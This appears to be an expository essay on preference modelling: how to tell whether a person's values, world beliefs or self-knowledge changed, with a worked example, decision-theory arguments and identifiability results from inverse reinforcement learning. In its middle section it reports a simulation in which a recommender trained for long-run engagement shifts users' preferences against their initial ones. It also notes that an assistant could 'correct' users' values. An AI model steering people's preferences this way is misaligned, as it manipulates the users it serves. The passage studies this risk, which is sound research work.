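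Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, compares three models of the phenomenon and finds that the difficulties arise when there are several decisions in several situations. We also need those further decisions to tell whether the fox's beliefs or his values changed. We could offer him another bunch that he has already seen to be sweet. If only his belief about the first bunch changed, he will rate the new one at 10, and if his values changed, he will rate it at 2.5. We could also let him bet on whether the first bunch is sweet. A fox who believes it is sour will bet that it isn't sweet, while one who has only lost interest in grapes will still bet that it is.

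Unlike the bet, the offer might hide a value change that had really happened. The fox disdained the grapes because they were out of reach, so handing him a bunch might revive his appetite. If he rates grapes at 2 when they hang too high and at 8 when somebody brings a ladder, there may be no single pair of beliefs and values that describes him in both situations. The modeller must then either let the fox's values depend on what he can get or find a reason to favour the values he has when the ladder is there.

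Whether a person's beliefs or values changed matters if the option they rejected becomes available. Ana may find that a running class is full for months and decide that running is dull. If she talked herself into a false belief about the class, then by her own values she would gain from hearing that a place has opened and that the class is as lively as she first thought. If she really stopped caring, the news is worth little to her. An assistant that looks only at her current low rating would not tell her in either case.

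### Reasons that come to mind

Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change. In their account, preferences change because different reasons become salient to the person. At any time, only some of an option's properties motivate the person. A fixed weighing relation ranks every possible set of motivating properties, and the person prefers whichever option's set of currently motivating properties ranks higher.

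Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student choosing between medicine, which a great professor teaches, physics, which includes a lot of mathematics, and biology, which offers neither. The student ranks a great professor above mathematics, and prefers either to neither. When both properties motivate her, she ranks medicine first, physics second and biology last. If she stops thinking about who teaches the courses, physics comes first and the other two tie. If neither property motivates her, she is indifferent between all three. She has the same information about the courses in all three cases.

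By the test, this is value change, because the beliefs never changed and so restoring them cannot bring back the old choice. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, and that it stays the same. They conclude that the model does not describe fundamental change. The three-way scheme does not fit this case well, because v has to cover both how someone weighs reasons and which reasons they have in mind. A designer who wants to separate the two must split v in two.

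The split could make a large difference for Ana. The assistant might ask her how she felt climbing the stairs last week, which she remembered but had not been thinking about. Perhaps fitness always deserved a weight of 30 by her own standards and got only 10 while it was at the back of her mind. (This stretches the model, in which a reason either motivates or does not.) Her rating goes from 3 to 7, as it would if the assistant had instilled a new concern. We could look for the difference by changing what she is thinking about. If her rating falls back to 3 after an evening spent thinking about films and rises again when someone mentions the stairs, then her attention is changing while her weights probably stay the same.

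Changes in salience cannot explain every change in preference, because Dietrich and List's model keeps the weighing relation fixed. If a student ranks having no motivating reason above having mathematics as a reason, she will never strictly prefer the mathematical course to the one with the great professor, whichever properties are salient to her. If she later becomes an enthusiastic mathematician, the model cannot explain the change. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality, and no likely law of psychology, that would rule out such a change.

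### If values are beliefs about what is good

One could also count values as beliefs, in which case nothing passes the test. On this view, a w of 30 means that Ana believes fitness is very good, and when w rises from 10 to 30, she has learned something or made a mistake. Philosophers call a precise version of this view desire as belief, according to which a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good.

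David Lewis argued that this cannot be right if people also follow standard decision theory. His argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose Ana gives a probability of one half to joining the class and, independently, one half to joining being good. By desire as belief, her desire to join is also one half. There are four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter. She then learns that at least one of the two is true, which rules out the combination in which she doesn't join and joining isn't good. Joining is good in two of the three remaining combinations, so her desire to join should rise to two thirds. But in decision theory the desirability of joining is an average over the ways in which she might join. The news ruled out none of these and didn't change their relative probabilities, so her desire should still be one half, which contradicts the first result.

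In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Lewis relied on a false premise, Invariance, which in this setting says that learning that something is true does not change how desirable it is. Lewis was using Jeffrey's theory, in which desirability is often understood as the value of news, and something already certain is not news. Once Ana knows that she has joined, "Ana joins" has a desirability of 0, however pleased she is. Learning other things also shifts the zero point, so her desire need not stay at one half in the example. Bradley and Stefánsson do not rescue the simplest form of the thesis, and they give their own counterexample to it. They defend a version in which things can be good to many different degrees and a person's desire for something matches how good they expect it to be, and they show that this version is consistent with decision theory.

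So the mathematics doesn't settle the matter, and ordinary experience counts somewhat against the view. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who decides that a peaceful and healthy life, without friends nagging her, is more important than smoking. Her judgement changes at once, but she still craves cigarettes, and the craving turns into aversion only after months without them. If her desire were her belief about what is good, it should not have lagged months behind her judgement. A defender can answer that the thesis covers only rational people and that she was irrational during those months. But most users of any real system will be irrational in the same way.

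Even someone who accepts desire as belief needs to keep w and p apart, because no study of people who took the class could show how good fitness is. But on this view, w can be wrong. An objective that scores Ana's options by correct beliefs would have to use the correct w as well as the correct p, and somebody would have to specify the correct w. An assistant that thought it knew the correct w could "correct" Ana's values and record the result as teaching. Designers who treat values as beliefs should be aware that they are allowing their systems to do this.

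### Hunger, tiredness and mood

Hunger changes what people choose within hours, often without changing what they believe. Suppose that toast is worth 8 to Ana when she is hungry and 1 when she is full, and that a film is always worth 5. By the test, her values change several times a day. A modeller who accepts this has to say at every meal whether her hungry or her full values count. Under the initial-reward objective, an assistant that first meets her when she is hungry will keep giving her toast rather than films for as long as it works for her, even when she is full.

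The usual alternative is to describe the outcomes more fully. Toast while hungry is always worth 8 and toast while full is always worth 1, and hunger is a fact about the situation, like the wilting of a plant. One reward function is then enough, and it is clear whose values count. But the modeller has to assign a value to hunger itself. If that value is 0, a system does better by making Ana skip lunch, because dinner is then worth 8 instead of the 5 she would get from the film. To prevent this, the value of hunger must be below −3. The modeller also assumes that Ana gives toast while hungry the same value whether she is hungry or full. If, while full, she plans tomorrow's lunch as though toast while hungry were worth only 4, her valuations in the two states disagree, and describing the toast more fully does not resolve the disagreement.

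Tiredness may affect her forecasts instead. A tired Ana might expect no enjoyment from the class where a rested Ana expects 1 point. We can test the tired forecast against how she feels afterwards. If she goes when tired and still gets 1 point, tiredness distorted her self-beliefs. If she gets nothing, her forecast was right, and the model should treat tiredness as part of the situation. A modeller who treats low moods as distorting beliefs without making this comparison is assuming that people judge better when cheerful.

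Or tiredness may leave all her ratings unchanged but make her choose less carefully, which lowers β in the softmax rule. If β fell from 3 to 1, a learner that kept it at 3 would wrongly infer that her preferences had changed, with the film's lead over the class shrinking from 2 points to about 0.7.

Giving passing states a separate variable avoids forcing them all into one of these places. It would also help with the two cases that Carroll and colleagues could not tell apart by ratings alone, in which most people side with Bob's earlier preferences but with the later preferences of Diana, who, unlike Bob, is tired. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn makes a similar point with two stories, which Cadilhac and colleagues retell. In one, a person is excited about an expensive holiday and can book it tonight or wait until morning, when there is an even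 chance that they will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, a person at a market can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with an even chance of being talked into a purchase they now think is a bad deal. Most of us would wait in the first story and refuse to listen in the second, yet the two have the same decision tree. The person is calmer in the morning and before the hawkers begin, so the choice should depend on when they are excited, not on which preference came first.

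The extra variable does not determine which state should have authority. Cadilhac and colleagues suppose that the person in both stories wants not to be impulsive, and they use that wish to choose between the states. Someone who valued spontaneity might book the holiday tonight, and that would not be a mistake. The modeller also has to decide when a state has lasted too long to count as temporary. The smoker's craving looked temporary for the first weeks, and her freedom from it also looked temporary at first.

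## Models that give values, beliefs and self-beliefs separate variables

Three different conversations can leave Ana rating the class at 7, so a model that tells them apart has to store more about her than the rating. A factored human-state model does this with a state of four variables, (x, v, b, q):

- x is the outside world. We can include her skills in it and, for simplicity, passing states such as hunger.
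- v is her values. She gives fitness a weight of w = 10, and she would get 5 points of enjoyment from running in a group, whether or not she knows it.
- b is her world beliefs, here the probability p = 0.2 that the class would make her fitter.
- q is her self-beliefs, here the probability 0.2 that she loves running in a group.

At each step the assistant takes an action a, and the next state can depend on everything in the current one:

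(x′, v′, b′, q′) ~ P(· | x, v, b, q, a)

The prime marks the next step, and ~ means "drawn from". This joint rule assumes almost nothing about people, because any variable can affect any other. The factored version limits what each variable responds to:

x′ ~ P(x′ | x, a, c)

b′(s) ∝ b(s) × P(z | s)

q′(k) ∝ q(k) × P(r | k)

v′ ~ P(v′ | v, a)

In the first line, c is what Ana chooses to do. The second line is Bayes' rule, where z is what she observes, s is a possible state of the world, and P(z | s) is how likely she thinks z would be if s were true. The ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The third line applies the same rule to the accounts k of herself, using as evidence the reward r that she experiences or remembers. In the last line, her values change by a separate process, which the assistant can affect but her beliefs cannot.

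The four variables still influence one another. What Ana observes depends on x, and how much she enjoys an evening depends on v, so x affects b and v affects q. But under the factored rule, caring more about fitness cannot by itself make her more confident that the class works, and believing that she loves group running cannot make her love it.

She chooses by the softmax rule, applied to the value she expects given both kinds of belief:

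P(c) ∝ exp(β × Σₖ q(k) × Σₒ b(o | c) × vₖ(o))

Here vₖ is Ana's values, with the parts she is unsure of filled in according to account k. She is unsure only about her enjoyment, so every vₖ contains her real w, and a change in w affects her choices immediately. Her real enjoyment affects her choices only once she has experienced or remembered it.

### One step for Ana, and the steps after it

In the first conversation, the assistant shows Ana a report of a good trial. Suppose she thinks such a report is six times as likely when the class works as when it doesn't. Her odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, so p rises from 0.2 to 0.6. In the second, it asks about school sport, and she remembers loving her relay team. She couldn't have such a memory if she got nothing from running with others, so q rises to 1. In the third, it praises athletic people, and w rises to 30. She rates the class at 7 in every case.

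The three cases diverge once she has new experiences. Suppose she goes once and discovers that she loves group running, if she didn't already know, and some months later becomes certain that the class improves her fitness.

| Conversation | w | p | q | Rating afterwards | Rating after one class | Rating once she is sure it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a good trial | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
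| Question about school sport | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Praise of athletic people | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 | 35 |

The same θ, with ratings of 7 for the class and 5 for the film, therefore leads to different ratings a week later, depending on how Ana arrived at it. A model that stores only those ratings is no longer Markov, because they don't contain everything that affects her next ratings. It will mispredict her later ratings even if nobody cares which of the three changes took place.

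The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues could avoid this by having three θs with identical ratings and different futures. But the designer would then need to know which θ Ana has, and so would have to track w, p and q anyway.

### Separate variables and separate dynamics

A model can have separate variables without separate dynamics. It may store v and b apart and still let each push the other around, as the joint rule allows. People's wishes do seem to affect what they believe, and Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, propose a rule for how. A person adopts the belief that maximises

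(how pleasant the belief is) + α × (how well it fits the evidence) − λ × (distance from the old belief)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number α measures how much the person cares about fitting the evidence, and λ how costly they find it to change their mind. If λ is close to 0, people believe whatever they like, and if it is very large, nothing changes their mind. For a belief with two possibilities, the maximum has a simple form:

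new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × exp(u/λ)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first possibility than under the second, and u is how much more pleasant it is to believe the first than the second. With α = λ = 1 and u = 0, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose that once Ana's w has tripled, she would like to think that the class works, so u = 1, and that α = λ = 1. The assistant has told her nothing about the class, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her odds still rise from 0.25 to 0.68, which makes p about 0.4, and she now rates the class at about 13 instead of 7. If changing her mind were ten times as hard, with λ = 10, p would only reach 0.22.

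In one simulation, Hyland and Albarracin gave two agents the same starting belief and the same evidence but opposite wishes. The agents' final beliefs were far apart when λ or α was small and converged as either parameter grew. These simulations reproduce the general pattern of polarisation, but nobody has yet fitted the model to data from real people.

Beliefs can also change preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users with separate variables for what they like and what they expect the recommender to show them. At each step, users move towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. A recommender can therefore change what users like by changing what they expect to see. In the simulation, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored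 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one trained to consider only the next choice. Scored by users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the other got 1.99.

Separate variables are enough to identify what changed. In the wishful thinking example, both w and p rose, and we could restore p to 0.2 to isolate the effect of the change in w. But a designer who wants an assistant to inform Ana without changing her values also needs a model of how the variables change, since a true report may change what she cares about as well as what she believes.

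### Inferring beliefs and desires from a walk

Psychologists have used models of this kind to study how people infer each other's mental states. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

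Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck, which appears nowhere in the scene, might be behind the building. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second. He also seems to like Korean food more than Lebanese.

The model, Bayesian theory of mind, makes this inference by working backwards from a planner. The planner acts in a partially observable MDP, which is an MDP whose state the chooser cannot fully see and must estimate. Walking has a small cost, and the planner chooses by the softmax rule. For a single action, the observer's conclusion is

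P(beliefs, desires, sights, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | sights, old beliefs) × P(sights | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

Here, desires are v and beliefs are b. Beliefs respond to what the student sees, while desires stay fixed for the whole walk, so the model gives the two separate variables and separate dynamics.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of 73 such walks. After each one, the participants rated how much the walker liked each truck and what he had first thought was in the far spot. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and the predictions of the full model and three simpler models.

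| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Walker always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at inferring desires too. A walker who knew the Mexican truck was absent would have no reason to go around the building, so without false beliefs the model has to treat the detour as a mistake. The movement cues did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, but they needed ten fitted weights and their predictions fell mostly into two clusters.

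In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the walker's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model in which the walker knows everything.

The walker was a triangle on a screen, so the experiments show that observers explain behaviour with separate beliefs and desires, but not that the people they watch have them. Baker and colleagues accept that we may overestimate how rationally others act. The model keeps desires fixed within a walk, so it could describe Ana's change of belief, but it could describe her change of values only if somebody fitted it once before the conversation and again afterwards.

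### People who give in to temptation

Someone with accurate beliefs may still choose badly because of poor self-control, which *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds to the model. The paper describes a person by five variables: beliefs about the world, a utility for each outcome, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how noisily they choose. The five together are written θ, but unlike the θ of a DR-MDP, this θ keeps them separate.

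Their agents divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + k × d (hyperbolic discounting). Suppose k = 1, a vegetarian meal is worth 10 and a doughnut 6. An agent starts six steps from the café and four from the doughnut shop. The meal is then worth 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and the doughnut 6/5 = 1.2, so the agent sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal about 3.3. A naive agent takes the route past the shop and buys the doughnut, while a sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

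In one scenario, Evans and colleagues gave their model and 50 people the same three observations of someone choosing where to eat. The person went to the doughnut shop twice, and once took the long way round to the vegetarian café. A learner that counts choices, or one that ignores self-control, would infer that the person prefers doughnuts. The model put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of the participants judged that the person preferred the café. The participants' figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is close to an even split, but it is far from the two-to-one preference for doughnuts that comes from counting the choices.

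The walker may take the long route for other reasons. In another version, a noodle shop on that route is closed, and the walker may not know it. One participant in a study by Evans and colleagues suggested that the walker may have been heading for noodles and settled for the café. Participants explained such walks by false beliefs and by preferences more often than by self-control, and the model ranked these explanations similarly.

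A naive agent falsely believes that its later choices will follow its present wishes. This belief is the closest thing to q in these models, but it concerns what the agent will do, not what it values, and the agent never learns from giving in to temptation. The utilities in Evans and colleagues' model are also fixed, so, like the food-truck model, it separates values from beliefs but doesn't describe how values change.

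### A preference state with layers

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, lets both change. Their transition rule is

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here θ covers only preferences, b is the person's beliefs about the world, and m is the way an interaction presents information and options. Designers choose m, and the trained system chooses a. Separating m from a makes it possible to ask whether Ana changed because of what the assistant recommended or because of how its makers built the screen.

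θ has four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far a system may move θ. They also say that their notation does not imply that the variables update independently, so the model separates the variables but leaves open how they change.

The model has no variable for self-beliefs. Since b covers only the world, Ana's discovery that she loves group running would have to appear as a change in θ, as if her preferences had changed. Her belief change causes a smaller problem. The second layer holds preferences for actions as means to an end, including her preference for the class as a way to get fit. When p rises, both b and that layer change, although she has learned only one thing. A modeller can avoid this double counting by calculating the second layer from b and the other layers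 instead of letting it vary on its own.

Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch and list what it leaves unspecified:

- how exactly to divide θ into layers
- how to measure conflict between the layers, a person's later dissatisfaction, and the distance between two preference states
- how much conflict, dissatisfaction and influence to tolerate
- which course of events to use as the baseline for influence
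- how to estimate the error in someone's beliefs

They also list the inputs to the transition rule without specifying how b and θ respond to them, so the model cannot yet predict how any particular conversation would affect Ana.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) uses two tightly coupled variables to model a person working alongside a robot. One holds the weights the person currently gives to competing aims, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and the other holds their longer-term beliefs. In this model the weights change quickly and the beliefs slowly, so a modeller can't assume that whatever changes slowly is the person's values.

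### Whether values and beliefs exist separately

Some critics think no such model can be right, because people do not have separate values and beliefs. The AI company Conjecture argues this in *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023). Its main example is politics, where people who meet evidence against their side tend to deny it or search it for flaws. A model that separates values from beliefs treats this as noise added to rational behaviour. But people have many biases, and each one requires more noise or another parameter. Conjecture takes this as a sign that the model's basic structure is wrong.

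It suggests instead that our values, beliefs and decision procedures are entangled and do not exist independently. For example, when a colleague criticises our idea for a new tool, our confidence that the tool will work is mixed up with our fondness for our own idea, so we have no separate set of beliefs about the tool for the criticism to correct. We can separate the two with effort, but only locally.

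Some of these cases can be explained without entanglement. As one reader commented under *Human decision processes are not well factored*, most of what we believe about distant matters comes from other people, and it is risky to accept information from those we are in conflict with. Suppose Ana suspects that the assistant's maker owns the gym. She may think the assistant would show her a good trial whether or not the class works. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and p stays at 0.2, so she disregards the trial only because of another belief.

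Where wishes do distort beliefs, a factored model can include the distortion in its dynamics. Hyland and Albarracin's rule produces both a preference for agreeable evidence and polarisation from one wish and two parameters, which answers the complaint about adding a parameter for every bias. The rule needs separate variables for the wish and the belief. Conjecture itself claims that changing beliefs can change values, and working out how much also requires separate variables for the two.

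A more radical view comes from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce its errors. The brain can correct a prediction to fit the world, as with a belief, or move the body to make the prediction come true, as with a desire. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) develops the idea that some predictions have priority over others and motivate action as desires do. If every desire is a prediction, a model may not need v and b as separate variables.

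People can think one outcome is most likely but want another. Ana may expect to stay at home on Thursday but want to go running. *Active inference and speech motor control*, following Yon, Heyes and Press's *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), explains that a single prediction can serve as a belief or a desire but not both at once. Someone reaching for a cup needs both a belief about where their hand is and a desire to move it to the cup. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a related theory that represents both preferences and beliefs as probabilities but keeps them separate.

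These replies support using two variables to describe people, but they do not show that the mind has two matching parts, and a weaker version of the objection still holds. To separate the effects of a new value from those of a new belief, we have to imagine Ana with one and not the other. This is easy for a running class, because she could say what she would do if she heard that it didn't work. But when being a runner is central to someone's sense of who they are, "running is good for you" may express both an expectation and an allegiance. Two modellers could then divide it differently between b and v and predict the same behaviour. Conjecture grants that the factored view works to some degree, and the degree probably varies by topic.

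People may also value a belief for itself. Hyland and Albarracin point out that someone who gives up a belief can lose trust, status or membership of a group. To include this, v would have to score the person's own beliefs as well as events in the world. An assistant that corrected such a belief without changing v could then leave the person worse off by their own values. But the person may overestimate the loss. In studies that Hyland and Albarracin cite, American partisans expected a much harsher reaction from their own side to a dissenting opinion than they would have met. An assistant could correct that expectation first.

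## Whether evidence can tell the three apart

A factored model stores w, p and e separately, but we still have to find their values. Ana's rating of 7 fits a change to p = 0.6, e = 5 or w = 30 alone, and also many combinations of smaller changes in all three. Some kinds of evidence would narrow this down, but others never would, however much we collected. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single out its value, and choices alone don't identify a person's beliefs and values.

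### Trading probabilities against values

In expected utility, only the product of a state's probability and its value affects a choice. Let b(s) be the probability a person gives to state s, and v(s, a) the value to them of what action a brings about there. Now pick any other probabilities b′(s), none of them zero, and define new values to compensate:

v′(s, a) = v(s, a) × b(s) / b′(s)

Σ b′(s) × v′(s, a) = Σ b(s) × v(s, a)

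The second line follows because b′(s) cancels. Every option has the same expected utility under b′ and v′ as under b and v, so a person makes the same choices with either pair, whatever options we offer them.

In Ana's example, the class would make her fitter in the first state but not in the second. The table shows two versions of her, one who gives the first state a probability of 0.2 and one who gives it 0.6.

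| | Value if the class would work | Value if it wouldn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, at p = 0.2 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Film, at p = 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Class, at p = 0.6 | 3.67 | 2 | 3 |
| Film, at p = 0.6 | 1.67 | 10 | 5 |

The second version looks absurd, because it makes a film six times as good to her in a world where running classes don't work. Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the standard account of how to infer probabilities from preferences, excludes such cases by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. But Ana's choices can't confirm that this assumption holds for her. If the second version were true, a modeller who followed Savage would still conclude that p was 0.2.

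The assumption is sensible for films and less so for money or health. Someone who pays a high premium for insurance against illness may think illness is likely, or may think she would need the money more if she were ill. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give a version of Savage's theory in which values can depend on events. The probabilities in it are no longer unique, so they need a separate economic argument to select one set. Mononen, however, shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that beliefs and values can often be told apart when people depart from expected utility, as they may when the odds are unclear to them. Real people do depart from it, but a modeller would then have to describe how.

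### Watching someone for longer

Following a person through a long series of decisions adds data without removing the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the size of what we observe with the size of what we want to know. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour consists of the probability of each action in each state. Two of the three probabilities determine the third, so unlimited data would give us 20 numbers. An explanation of that behaviour consists of a discount factor, which is how much the person weighs the future, together with their rewards and their beliefs about where each action leads:

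1 + |S| × (|A| − 1) + |S|² × |A| = 1 + 20 + 300 = 321

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. Other ways of counting give slightly different totals, but all are far above 20. For example, the ten probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1, so only 270 of the 300 are free.

Most of the excess lies in the beliefs, yet the rewards would be ambiguous even if we knew the beliefs exactly. For any function h that gives a number to each state, the reward function

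r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ h(s′) × P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where γ is the discount factor and P gives the probabilities of the next state. Adding h in this way is called reward shaping. Suppose that γ = 1 and that h is 10 when Ana is fit and 0 when she isn't. The formula then pays her in advance for the fitness she can expect and takes the payment back when she gets it. The class itself becomes worth 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and being fit becomes worth 10 − 10 = 0. So an Ana who wants to be fit behaves exactly like an Ana who cares nothing for fitness and simply enjoys the class more.

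The two versions of Ana rate the class differently once its chances change. If a better coach raises the probability to 0.6, the Ana who wants to be fit rates the class at 7, while the other still rates it at 3. But if a price rise takes 1 point off the class, both rate it at 2. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites proofs that some important predictions hold even when rewards and beliefs are only partly identified.

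Economists often cut the 321 down by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the beliefs from how often the outcomes occur. For Ana this would hide what we want to find. Suppose the class really works with probability 0.6, and that she believed 0.2 until the assistant corrected her. A researcher who assumes that she was right all along uses 0.6 both times, and with e = 1 computes w as (3 − 1) / 0.6 = 3.3 before the conversation and (7 − 1) / 0.6 = 10 after it. He concludes that her concern for fitness tripled, when only her belief about the class changed.

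### When the person may also be making mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for people who choose badly in unknown ways. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, returns the policy we observe.

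Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. If Ana always goes to the film, the following three explanations fit her behavior perfectly.

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner picks the film regardless.
- Her only wish is to do whatever she in fact does, and her planner is flawless.
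- She hates doing what she does, and her planner reliably picks the worst option.

Observing a person in more environments helps resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but it need not help distinguish value change, belief change and self-knowledge. However many other situations we watched her in, we could extend all three explanations to cover them.

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program containing a planner and a reward function needs only one more short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, to produce the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations above is the policy plus a short instruction, so they are about as simple as an explanation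 can be.

The explanation we would accept is longer, because it has to include facts about human error that the policy doesn't determine. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the strength of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the acceptable explanation is longer, but label this a conjecture. Their result about opposites doesn't depend on it. Adding a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana likes films or hates them.

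In practice, nobody would conclude that she loathes them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to "normative assumptions", which people bring to each other's behaviour without having learned them by observing it, such as assumptions about what counts as roughly sensible. People share many of these assumptions, but they also vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order in which questions are asked.

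The theorem also covers changes, because we can apply it once before the conversation and once after. We can keep Ana's reward function fixed and attribute the whole change to the planner, which contains her beliefs, so her behaviour alone can never prove that her values changed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the impossibility result applies to a learner that must infer both the reward function and the model of behaviour from a single stream of data. They doubt that anyone will fully eliminate ambiguity outside very narrow domains. But a learner with a second source of information can do better, and several such sources exist.

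### What makes the inference possible again

Sometimes we already know what a person wants, and can use their choices to infer what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer from their serves how they thought each serve direction affected their chances of winning. If a player avoids a serve that would win him more games, he must be misjudging it, because the study assumes he wants to win.

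We can build a situation like this for Ana by offering her a choice between £10 if a stranger who joins the class gets fitter and £10 with some stated chance. If she starts to prefer the stated chance when it passes 0.2, then 0.2 is her probability that the stranger will get fitter. Her values don't affect this choice, since she wants the £10 equally either way. We don't offer her £10 for getting fitter herself, because that would give her a reason to train harder, and £10 may be worth more to her when she is fit. We still don't know whether she thinks she would do as well as the stranger.

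We can infer a person's beliefs from their behavior if we know their goal, and we can sometimes infer their values by observing them in two environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that this recovers a person's rewards, up to a constant, if the environments' probabilities differ enough. We solved for Ana's w and e in the same way, from her ratings at p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. This required assuming that her values were the same both times.

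A third source is a set of tasks whose rewards we know. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, describe this as the practical way around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In earlier studies they list, researchers observed people performing tasks with known goals and inferred how noisily those people chose or what they wrongly believed about the effects of their actions. A learner can then allow for the same errors when the goal is unknown. Schwarzer and colleagues instead use no explicit model of the person. They train a system on many examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour, and they prove that with enough data it makes the best inference the behaviour allows.

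The proof requires people to behave the same way during training and afterwards. An assistant that changes its users could break this condition. To apply the method to Ana, we would also need examples of people whose ratings rose for a known reason, and some other way of establishing that reason.

Finally, we can fix the value of one action in every state, which economists call a normalisation or an anchor. One recent study of people who read fiction in instalments, described in the same review, sets the value of giving up the story at zero to separate how much readers enjoy the next episode from how much they look forward to later ones. With an anchor, and with the beliefs and the discount factor known, there are as many unknown rewards as observed numbers. But according to the review, a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

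Ana's film is an anchor of this kind. We have assumed that she switched to the class because its value rose from 3 to 7 while the film's stayed at 5. She would also have switched if the assistant had instead put her off films, so that the film fell from 5 to 1 while the class stayed at 3. To find out which happened, we could check whether she still prefers a film to some third option, such as a walk.

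### Two more choices for Ana

Suppose the film has kept its value and the conversation changed only one of w, p and e. Two more options are then enough to find out which one changed. The first is a fitness plan that Ana expects to be no fun but believes has a 0.9 chance of making her fitter, so it is worth 0.9 × w to her. The second is a version of the running class that can't make her fitter, perhaps a sociable run that is too short, and it is worth e.

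We offer her the plan against a weekend away worth 20, and the sociable run against a walk worth 3.5.

| What changed | Fitness plan | Plan or weekend (20)? | Run with no fitness gain | Run or walk (3.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the class (p = 0.6) | 9 | Weekend | 1 | Walk |
| Her knowledge of what she enjoys (e = 5) | 9 | Weekend | 5 | Run |
| Her values (w = 30) | 27 | Plan | 1 | Walk |

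Each row has a different pair of answers because each option limits what can change its rating. In the sociable run p is 0, so how much she cares about fitness doesn't affect the rating. In the plan p is already close to 1, so becoming more optimistic about every kind of exercise could raise the plan's rating to 10 at most. Only a change in w could raise it above 20.

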